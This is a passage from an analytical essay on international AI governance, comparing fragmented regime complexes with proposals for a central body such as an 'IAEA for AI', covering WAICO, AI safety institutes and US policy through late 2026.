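| **Institutions do similar jobs** | Peacekeeping: regional bodies overlap, but reliance on the UN restrains disputes | Biodiversity: overlapping rules, weak compliance |

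Researchers compared these expectations with eight regime complexes, most of which fitted. One exception was the euro crisis, where governments complied more than the structure would suggest because the states in charge made the institutions work together. Structure probably doesn't fully explain the other cases either. Banking regulators may cooperate because they all fear a financial crisis, whereas protecting biodiversity often means giving up income from land. The account is still useful for AI because it shows that having many institutions need not be a problem if they divide the work or defer to one another.

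### Conflict, coordination and catalyst

Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought it was too early to tell whether the AI bodies would organise themselves or come into conflict. Their second recommendation was therefore to monitor the regime complex and ask whether the principles and rules of different bodies contradict each other (conflict), whether the bodies take steps to work together (coordination), and whether the regime complex organises itself to fill gaps in governance (catalyst).

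Cihon, Maas and Kemp proposed three ways to study whether institutions conflict or cooperate. Researchers could survey experts and practitioners. They could also use network analysis to trace which institutions cite one another's documents. If two groups of institutions cited only their own members, that would suggest separate camps, while a document that every institution cited might be serving as a common standard. Finally, researchers could use software to compare the texts and find statements that contradict or imply one another. This was difficult in 2020, but language models have made it much easier.

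Comparing texts could still mislead. Suppose one agreement requires companies to publish their safety tests and another requires them to keep the tests secret. This is a serious conflict if the same company is subject to both, but perhaps not a conflict if the agreements cover different countries. A useful monitor would have to record whom each rule binds as well as what it requires. Citations can also mislead, since an institution may cite a document out of politeness and then ignore it.

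Cihon and colleagues suggested that the OECD's AI Policy Observatory or the UN's coordination board of agency heads could review the results regularly, to inform a democratic decision on further centralisation. Both belong to organisations with their own AI programmes and so have a stake in the outcome. Cihon and colleagues also do not say how much conflict, or how many unfilled gaps, would show that fragmentation had failed. Without some agreement on this in advance, each side could read the same results as support for its own position.

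### Mapping the institutions

Researchers have since begun to describe the regime complex. *Mapping global AI governance*, by Lewin Schmitt, sorted initiatives by who drives them and whether they work inside the existing architecture. Geith, in *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, used new data on the years 2015 to 2024 to measure the complex's scale, diversity, density and hierarchy. These are, roughly, how many institutions there are, how much they vary, how closely they overlap and whether some have authority over others.

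Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg then coded more than a hundred institutions in *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (2025). They found that the field has no hierarchy, is concentrated in Europe and is only weakly differentiated by function, according to the summary in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026). This would put AI near biodiversity in the table above, where we should expect the most forum shopping and the least compliance. But that is a prediction from the structure, because mapping institutions does not measure whether governments exploit the overlaps.

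Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, asked what the institutions value. In June 2026 they coded fifteen instruments and institutions on who may join, how developed their machinery is and which principles they emphasise. They gave each principle a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and combined five of them into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

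The EU's AI Act scored −2.0 and the Global Partnership on AI −1.0. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025, scored +2.0. Guey and colleagues found that no established multilateral body combined membership open to every state with a focus on sovereignty and development. Only WAICO and a 2023 Chinese declaration occupied that position. They see WAICO as the start of a second pole in AI governance, and think it will most likely serve as a place where developing countries agree on common positions.

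The difference in emphasis between the Chinese and Western bodies looks real, but the claim of an empty position is fragile. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is open to all states, gives development the highest score and has an orientation of +1.0, compared with +1.5 for the Chinese declaration. If the coders had scored UNESCO one step higher on sovereignty, development or openness, or one step lower on rights or safety, the two would have tied. The index also adds three principles but subtracts only two, so an instrument that gave full weight to all five would score +1, and zero is not a neutral midpoint.

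Guey and colleagues also acknowledge that they had not tested whether independent coders would give the same scores, and that fifteen cases are a small selection. Another limit they acknowledge is that they judged WAICO by its founders' stated intentions, while several of the comparators had legal texts agreed through negotiation. In June 2026 WAICO had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, and it scored 1 out of 5 for its machinery.

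On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

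If their reading was right, Guey and colleagues expected WAICO's members to be mainly developing countries, and few of them to belong to the Global Partnership on AI. None of the six countries just named was a founder of that partnership, which fits, but a proper test needs the full membership list. What the members will do together matters more. WAICO would fill a gap if it paid for computing power or training in poorer countries, but it could create a conflict if it wrote rival technical standards.

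### Have they organised themselves?

Events since 2020 provide the most evidence on the third question, whether the regime complex fills gaps. Governments have created several new institutions without a central body to direct them. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess research on AI, which is much of what Canada and France had wanted in 2018. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

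The remaining gaps are mostly in security. Cihon and colleagues named AI-enabled cyberwarfare and high-level machine intelligence as problems that international law did not clearly cover, and neither has its own treaty today. The Council of Europe's convention does not apply to national defence. States have agreed only to keep working on a text on autonomous weapons. Separate institutions have thus been fairly good at adding forums and expert advice, which require little of powerful states, but much worse at restraining those states.

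In July 2024, the members of the Global Partnership on AI merged it with the OECD's AI work, removing the duplication that the United States had feared. Supporters of polycentric governance expect this kind of self-organisation, but the merger was relatively easy because the partnership's secretariat was already at the OECD and many countries belonged to both.

The network of AI safety institutes is another example. The institutes are mostly government bodies that test advanced models. Ten members launched the network in November 2024, and they have run joint tests to make their methods more comparable. Politics has affected even this technical work. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network still exists, but it now describes its purpose more narrowly, having dropped "safety"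 in favour of measurement, evaluation and science.

In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) makes the broader claim that diverse forums are aligning on using AI to solve shared problems without demanding uniform rules. This may be true, but two forums can both promote AI in medicine and still disagree about who is liable when it harms a patient. A few successful examples also cannot show how common coordination is among more than a hundred institutions, or how often it fails.

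Nobody seems to have measured conflict the way Cihon and colleagues proposed. Guey and colleagues come closest, but they measured differences in emphasis, which need not be contradictions. India is a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI and also belongs to the BRICS group of emerging economies, whose AI statement scored +2.0 against the partnership's −1.0. India evidently did not find the two incompatible. To establish a conflict, someone would have to identify a government or company that cannot comply with one set of rules without breaking another.

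Researchers could still reconstruct part of the missing record, because most of the institutions' documents are public and dated. They could compare texts from 2020 and 2026 to see whether contradictions have become more common. The surveys are harder to replace, because later events will affect how officials remember their institutions' cooperation in 2020.

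## Does advanced AI call for a central body of its own?

There is still no treaty on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although failing to govern it could do more harm than failing to govern any other kind of AI. In *Fragmentation and the Future*, Cihon and colleagues apply their trade-offs to the potential development of HLMI, but even in this extreme case they remain undecided about centralisation.

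### What HLMI changes

The potential harm from advanced AI favours a powerful central body. In 2019 advice to the UN, published by Kemp's research centre, CSER, Cihon, Maas, Kemp and their colleagues warned that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) could cause catastrophic damage, by accident or through strategic misuse, if its values did not match those of wider society. If one country hosted a dangerous project, others would want a body with the authority to inspect it and stop it. The conference paper by Cihon and colleagues adds that forum shopping could delay or weaken rules on time-sensitive problems, and gives HLMI as an example.

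Speed and uncertainty make such a body harder to design, and even the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is unsettled. The 2019 advice defines HLMI as a system that performs as well as an average human on most cognitive tests and economically relevant tasks. The 2020 papers use a stricter definition, under which the system must outperform human workers at every task. A treaty that used the first definition would take effect much earlier than one that used the second.

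A treaty could avoid the definition by regulating computing power, but its thresholds would go out of date. Maas, in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, mentions that the United States revised its threshold for a "supercomputer" six times, from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2001. That is an increase by a factor of about 436, or a doubling roughly every 14 months. The United States could make these changes on its own authority, but an international body whose members all had to approve each one would probably have fallen behind.

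Maas's talk *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the underlying problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, regulators cannot predict its effects well. Once they can, people have come to depend on it and powerful interests resist control. International lawyers have sometimes acted too early, as when they debated a treaty on the centre of the Earth in the 1950s. Governments have also missed opportunities, as when they failed to agree on the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology in the 1940s. Effective governance of nuclear weapons came decades later.

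Cihon and colleagues cite research that associates uncertainty about technology and preferences with somewhat more centralised regimes, so not all uncertainty counts against a central body. A plausible reason for the association is that a standing organisation can decide new cases without a new treaty. Uncertainty about high-level machine intelligence is therefore a better argument against writing detailed technical rules into a treaty than against having an organisation.

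### Designing a body that can change

Cihon, Maas and Kemp's first recommendation describes a central body that is adaptable and powerful, with a manageable mandate for a coherent set of issues. One mandate they suggest would cover both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and military uses of AI.

These issues are all dangerous, but they would not be easy to govern together. Companies train the most advanced models in large commercial data centres, while armed forces test weapons in secret, so an inspector would need very different access to each. The conference paper's alternative mandate, large-scale computing, is more coherent because the same inspectors and measurements could cover most of it. But it would miss dangerous systems that need little computing power.

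To keep a regime from becoming outdated, Cihon and colleagues list several design features, which they explain only briefly:

- **Modular expansion** lets a body start with a few tasks and add others later. An AI treaty might begin with shared safety tests and add inspections through a separate protocol.
- **Periodic renegotiation** sets dates for revising the rules, so that governments do not first have to agree that a revision is necessary.
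- **Sunset clauses** make a rule or power expire unless members renew it.
- **Principles-based regulation** specifies an aim, such as keeping a system under human control, and leaves the method open.

The first of these resembles a framework convention, in which states agree on general commitments and add more specific protocols later. The UN climate convention and its Kyoto Protocol have this structure. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) examine the prospects for such a convention on AI.

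The other features can keep a body up to date, but they can also weaken it. If renewing a sunset clause requires consensus, any member can end the rule by withholding its consent, much as the United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body. Letting a large majority renew a rule would be safer, though powerful states might then refuse to join. Principles-based regulation also needs somebody to decide whether a company has met the aim, and whoever decides has considerable power. A government may also hesitate to limit its own AI projects if it expects its rivals' obligations to expire in three years.

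Cihon, Maas and Kemp say that such approaches have often worked, partly because of decentralisation. Their success is therefore weaker evidence that the same features would keep a central body adaptable.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp warn that a badly designed body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation" if it survives. Governments could point to an ineffective AI organisation as a reason not to create a better one. A spectacular failure could also discredit later proposals. Even a successful design may spread to problems it does not suit. Cihon and colleagues trace the use of targets and timetables from a convention on air pollution to the Montreal Protocol, then to Kyoto, then to most countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement.

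But fragmentation can also become permanent. In 1970 the American diplomat George Kennan proposed an international environmental agency. Maas cites this as a missed opportunity, because environmental law has remained fragmented. The warning is a good reason to design carefully, but it does not show that waiting is safer.

### Proposals for a dedicated body

In spring 2023 OpenAI's cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The three cofounders wanted the AI body to inspect the most capable systems and have no authority over weaker ones.

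Researchers have proposed bodies with several different tasks. Maas sorts them by function:

| Main task | Earlier example | Proposal for AI | Difficulty or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build scientific consensus | UN climate panel | Commission on Frontier AI | Informs policy without prescribing it |
| Coordinate national rules | WTO, UN aviation agency | International AI Organization | States may see little reason to join |
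| Enforce restrictions | IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organization, Multinational AGI Consortium | Requires very intrusive oversight |
| Respond to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board | May act too late to prevent harm |

Only a body that enforces restrictions could stop a dangerous project, but it would require more from states than other kinds of body. The IAEA took a long time to become effective. Governments founded it in 1957, gave it a leading role in non-proliferation about a decade later, and significantly strengthened its inspections only in 1997. That slow pace is a reason not to copy the IAEA for a fast-moving technology, though it also shows that an international body can start weak and gain powers, much as Cihon, Maas and Kemp recommend.

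Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed the proposals made since 2023 in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and recommended a conditional treaty. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to accept audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The rule would be central, but existing national institutes would do much of the work. Governments would still have to give the network the power to pause development, which the present network lacks.

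### The case for a regime complex

In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick give three reasons for preferring several institutions. AI governance has to make progress on many issues at once, so it makes sense to divide the work. Membership can vary by subject, so that every country takes part in some discussions and a small group in others. Governments can also begin with non-binding agreements instead of waiting years for a treaty.

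Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, argue against an IAEA for AI. They doubt that AI is similar enough to nuclear technology, because AI has no settled boundaries and lacks the same physical bottlenecks in materials. A central regulator would need unprecedented powers, including access to companies' private work, and companies would have stronger commercial reasons to capture it than they had with the IAEA. Roberts and colleagues would rather strengthen the existing institutions by aligning their targets, sharing information and creating ways to resolve conflicts. In the meantime, the OECD could supply expertise, preferably at the request of a more representative group such as the G20.

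Roberts and colleagues, whose main precedent is climate policy, think an incremental approach is more likely to succeed in a field with many separate problems. After the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed, governments relied less on a single global bargain and also encouraged action by cities and companies. A similar approach may work for biased algorithms or AI in medicine. The precedent is less reassuring for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because climate negotiators spent decades learning from failure and AI developers may leave regulators much less time.

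The Brookings paper compares AI governance to the internet, which has no central governing body. It recommends a distributed "network of networks", in which a failure at one point need not stop the rest, and calls consolidation "premature and ill-suited" to a technology this complex and fast-moving. But the ability to route around obstacles, which is useful for internet traffic, is dangerous for safety rules, because a company refused permission to train a model in one country could move the project to another. The paper also acknowledges that engineers had to add security to the internet afterwards, which might not be possible with AI after a catastrophe.

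### Disagreements about facts and about scope

Much of this dispute is about scope. OpenAI's founders wanted an authority for a small number of very advanced projects, while the Brookings piece argues against consolidating international AI governance in general. An inspectorate for the largest training runs, alongside separate bodies for cars, medicine and copyright, could satisfy both positions. Klein and Patrick leave room for this arrangement because they treat collective security, including preparation for artificial general intelligence, as a separate function and accept that some functions may need entirely new institutions.

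Part of Roberts and colleagues' case also depends on the body's scope. The regulator they describe would need unprecedented powers because it would handle the whole range of AI issues. A body that covered only frontier training would need fewer powers, though it would still need access to information inside companies. Their worry that new institutions would further fragment governance applies to a narrow body too.

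The claim about bottlenecks is factual. Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips, and Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, notes that US export controls have restricted access to them. Roberts and colleagues themselves say that the capacity to develop AI is highly concentrated, and that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to address the key risks. The two statements are compatible if they refer to different stages. Governments can watch the data centres where companies train frontier models, but they have much less control once anyone can download a model. A treaty based on computing power would therefore depend on preventing the theft of models and limiting the publication of the most dangerous ones.

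Whether governments agree on the danger is also a factual question, and the answer can change. Roberts and colleagues wrote in 2024 that consensus on the existential risk of nuclear weapons had helped the IAEA, and that AI lacked a similar consensus. But some of the disagreement is about priorities. Roberts and colleagues also complain that companies have shifted attention from harms their products already cause to more speculative ones. Someone could accept every forecast about HLMI and still want governments to spend more of their limited time on present harms.

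### Is structure the wrong problem?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp concede that centralisation may solve the wrong problem, because the main obstacle may be geopolitical. As they had noted of trade and finance, a central institution may only reflect the power of the states behind it. They add that founding one could use up scarce political attention and move discussions away from more experienced organisations. The power struggle would continue, and the new institution would add complexity.

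Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, extends this objection to companies in his October 2026 review of Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). Companies decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly to build it, what safeguards to use and when to release it. He notes that states made commitments about their own laws in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

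The objection is serious, but it doesn't make a treaty useless. Treaties normally reach companies through states, and the frontier companies are in only a few countries. If those governments agreed to license large training runs, the companies could not lawfully ignore the requirement. The harder problem, as Chesterman's review suggests, is that governments may not want to restrain the companies, because large parts of the economy now depend on their success. A regime complex has the same problem, because it relies on the same governments.

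In his book, Maas leans towards the regime complex. Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, reports that Maas considers a polycentric system the most realistic prospect and values its flexibility. This differs from the 2019 advice to create a dedicated UN regime. Maas's framework has five steps: examine whether new regimes are politically viable, map the existing ones, track whether they are becoming more fragmented or integrated, assess the consequences, and look for ways to make the system more effective, resilient and coherent. He does not prescribe a single institutional design.

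Maas also does not accept that present politics settles the matter. The book's summary, published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes AI governance as a human choice that depends on global institutions. In the self-interview about the book, Maas responds to doubts about the multilateral system by arguing that governance can be effective without a comprehensive worldwide treaty, that the political conditions for governing technology have shifted suddenly before and could do so again, and that many of the book's ideas also apply to domestic law.

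The point about domestic law partly answers Chesterman's objection, since national governments can regulate companies directly. But it does not explain why they would. Rayón-Viña similarly finds that the book pays relatively little attention to who gains and loses from reform. Maas may be right that conditions can change quickly, but the framework is more useful for choosing a policy than for persuading a powerful government to adopt it.

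### The politics of late 2026

US policy shows how quickly a government can tighten or loosen its control of advanced AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on certain advanced models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, though it kept controls on chips. Concerns about cybersecurity then led it to provide for government scrutiny of frontier models before release. According to Chesterman, this scrutiny was voluntary and its benchmarking process classified.

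On 28 July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems increasingly do the work of improving AI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, according to Axios.

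The letter's proposal falls well short of an IAEA. A treaty to slow development would need a way to check that other countries were complying, but a few governments could start developing such a method without founding an organisation. The calls also suggest that companies do not simply resist control, though the same companies might not accept intrusive inspections or rules that would make them lose their lead.

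President Trump has not endorsed an international regulator. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November 2026 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". While that remains the US position, a treaty that can halt frontier projects is very unlikely. Earlier that month, according to Reuters, he had said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. An agreement binding both countries equally could in principle meet this condition better than domestic rules, but only if each could verify what the other was doing.

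Trust is also poor on the Chinese side. Roberts and colleagues report that at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that US export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation. So the chip controls that give the United States influence over frontier AI also make an agreement harder to reach.

Chesterman argues that major changes to global institutions require a crisis, as the Second World War preceded the United Nations. If an AI crisis changed governments' minds, they might have to design a body in a hurry. They would probably copy an existing one, since research cited by Maas finds that states tend to model new organisations on old ones to reduce uncertainty and cost. They could then end up with the badly designed institution that Cihon, Maas and Kemp feared. Researchers and officials can reduce that risk now, without waiting for the United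 States to accept regulation, by working out how a body would set its thresholds, who could change them and what inspectors would need to see.
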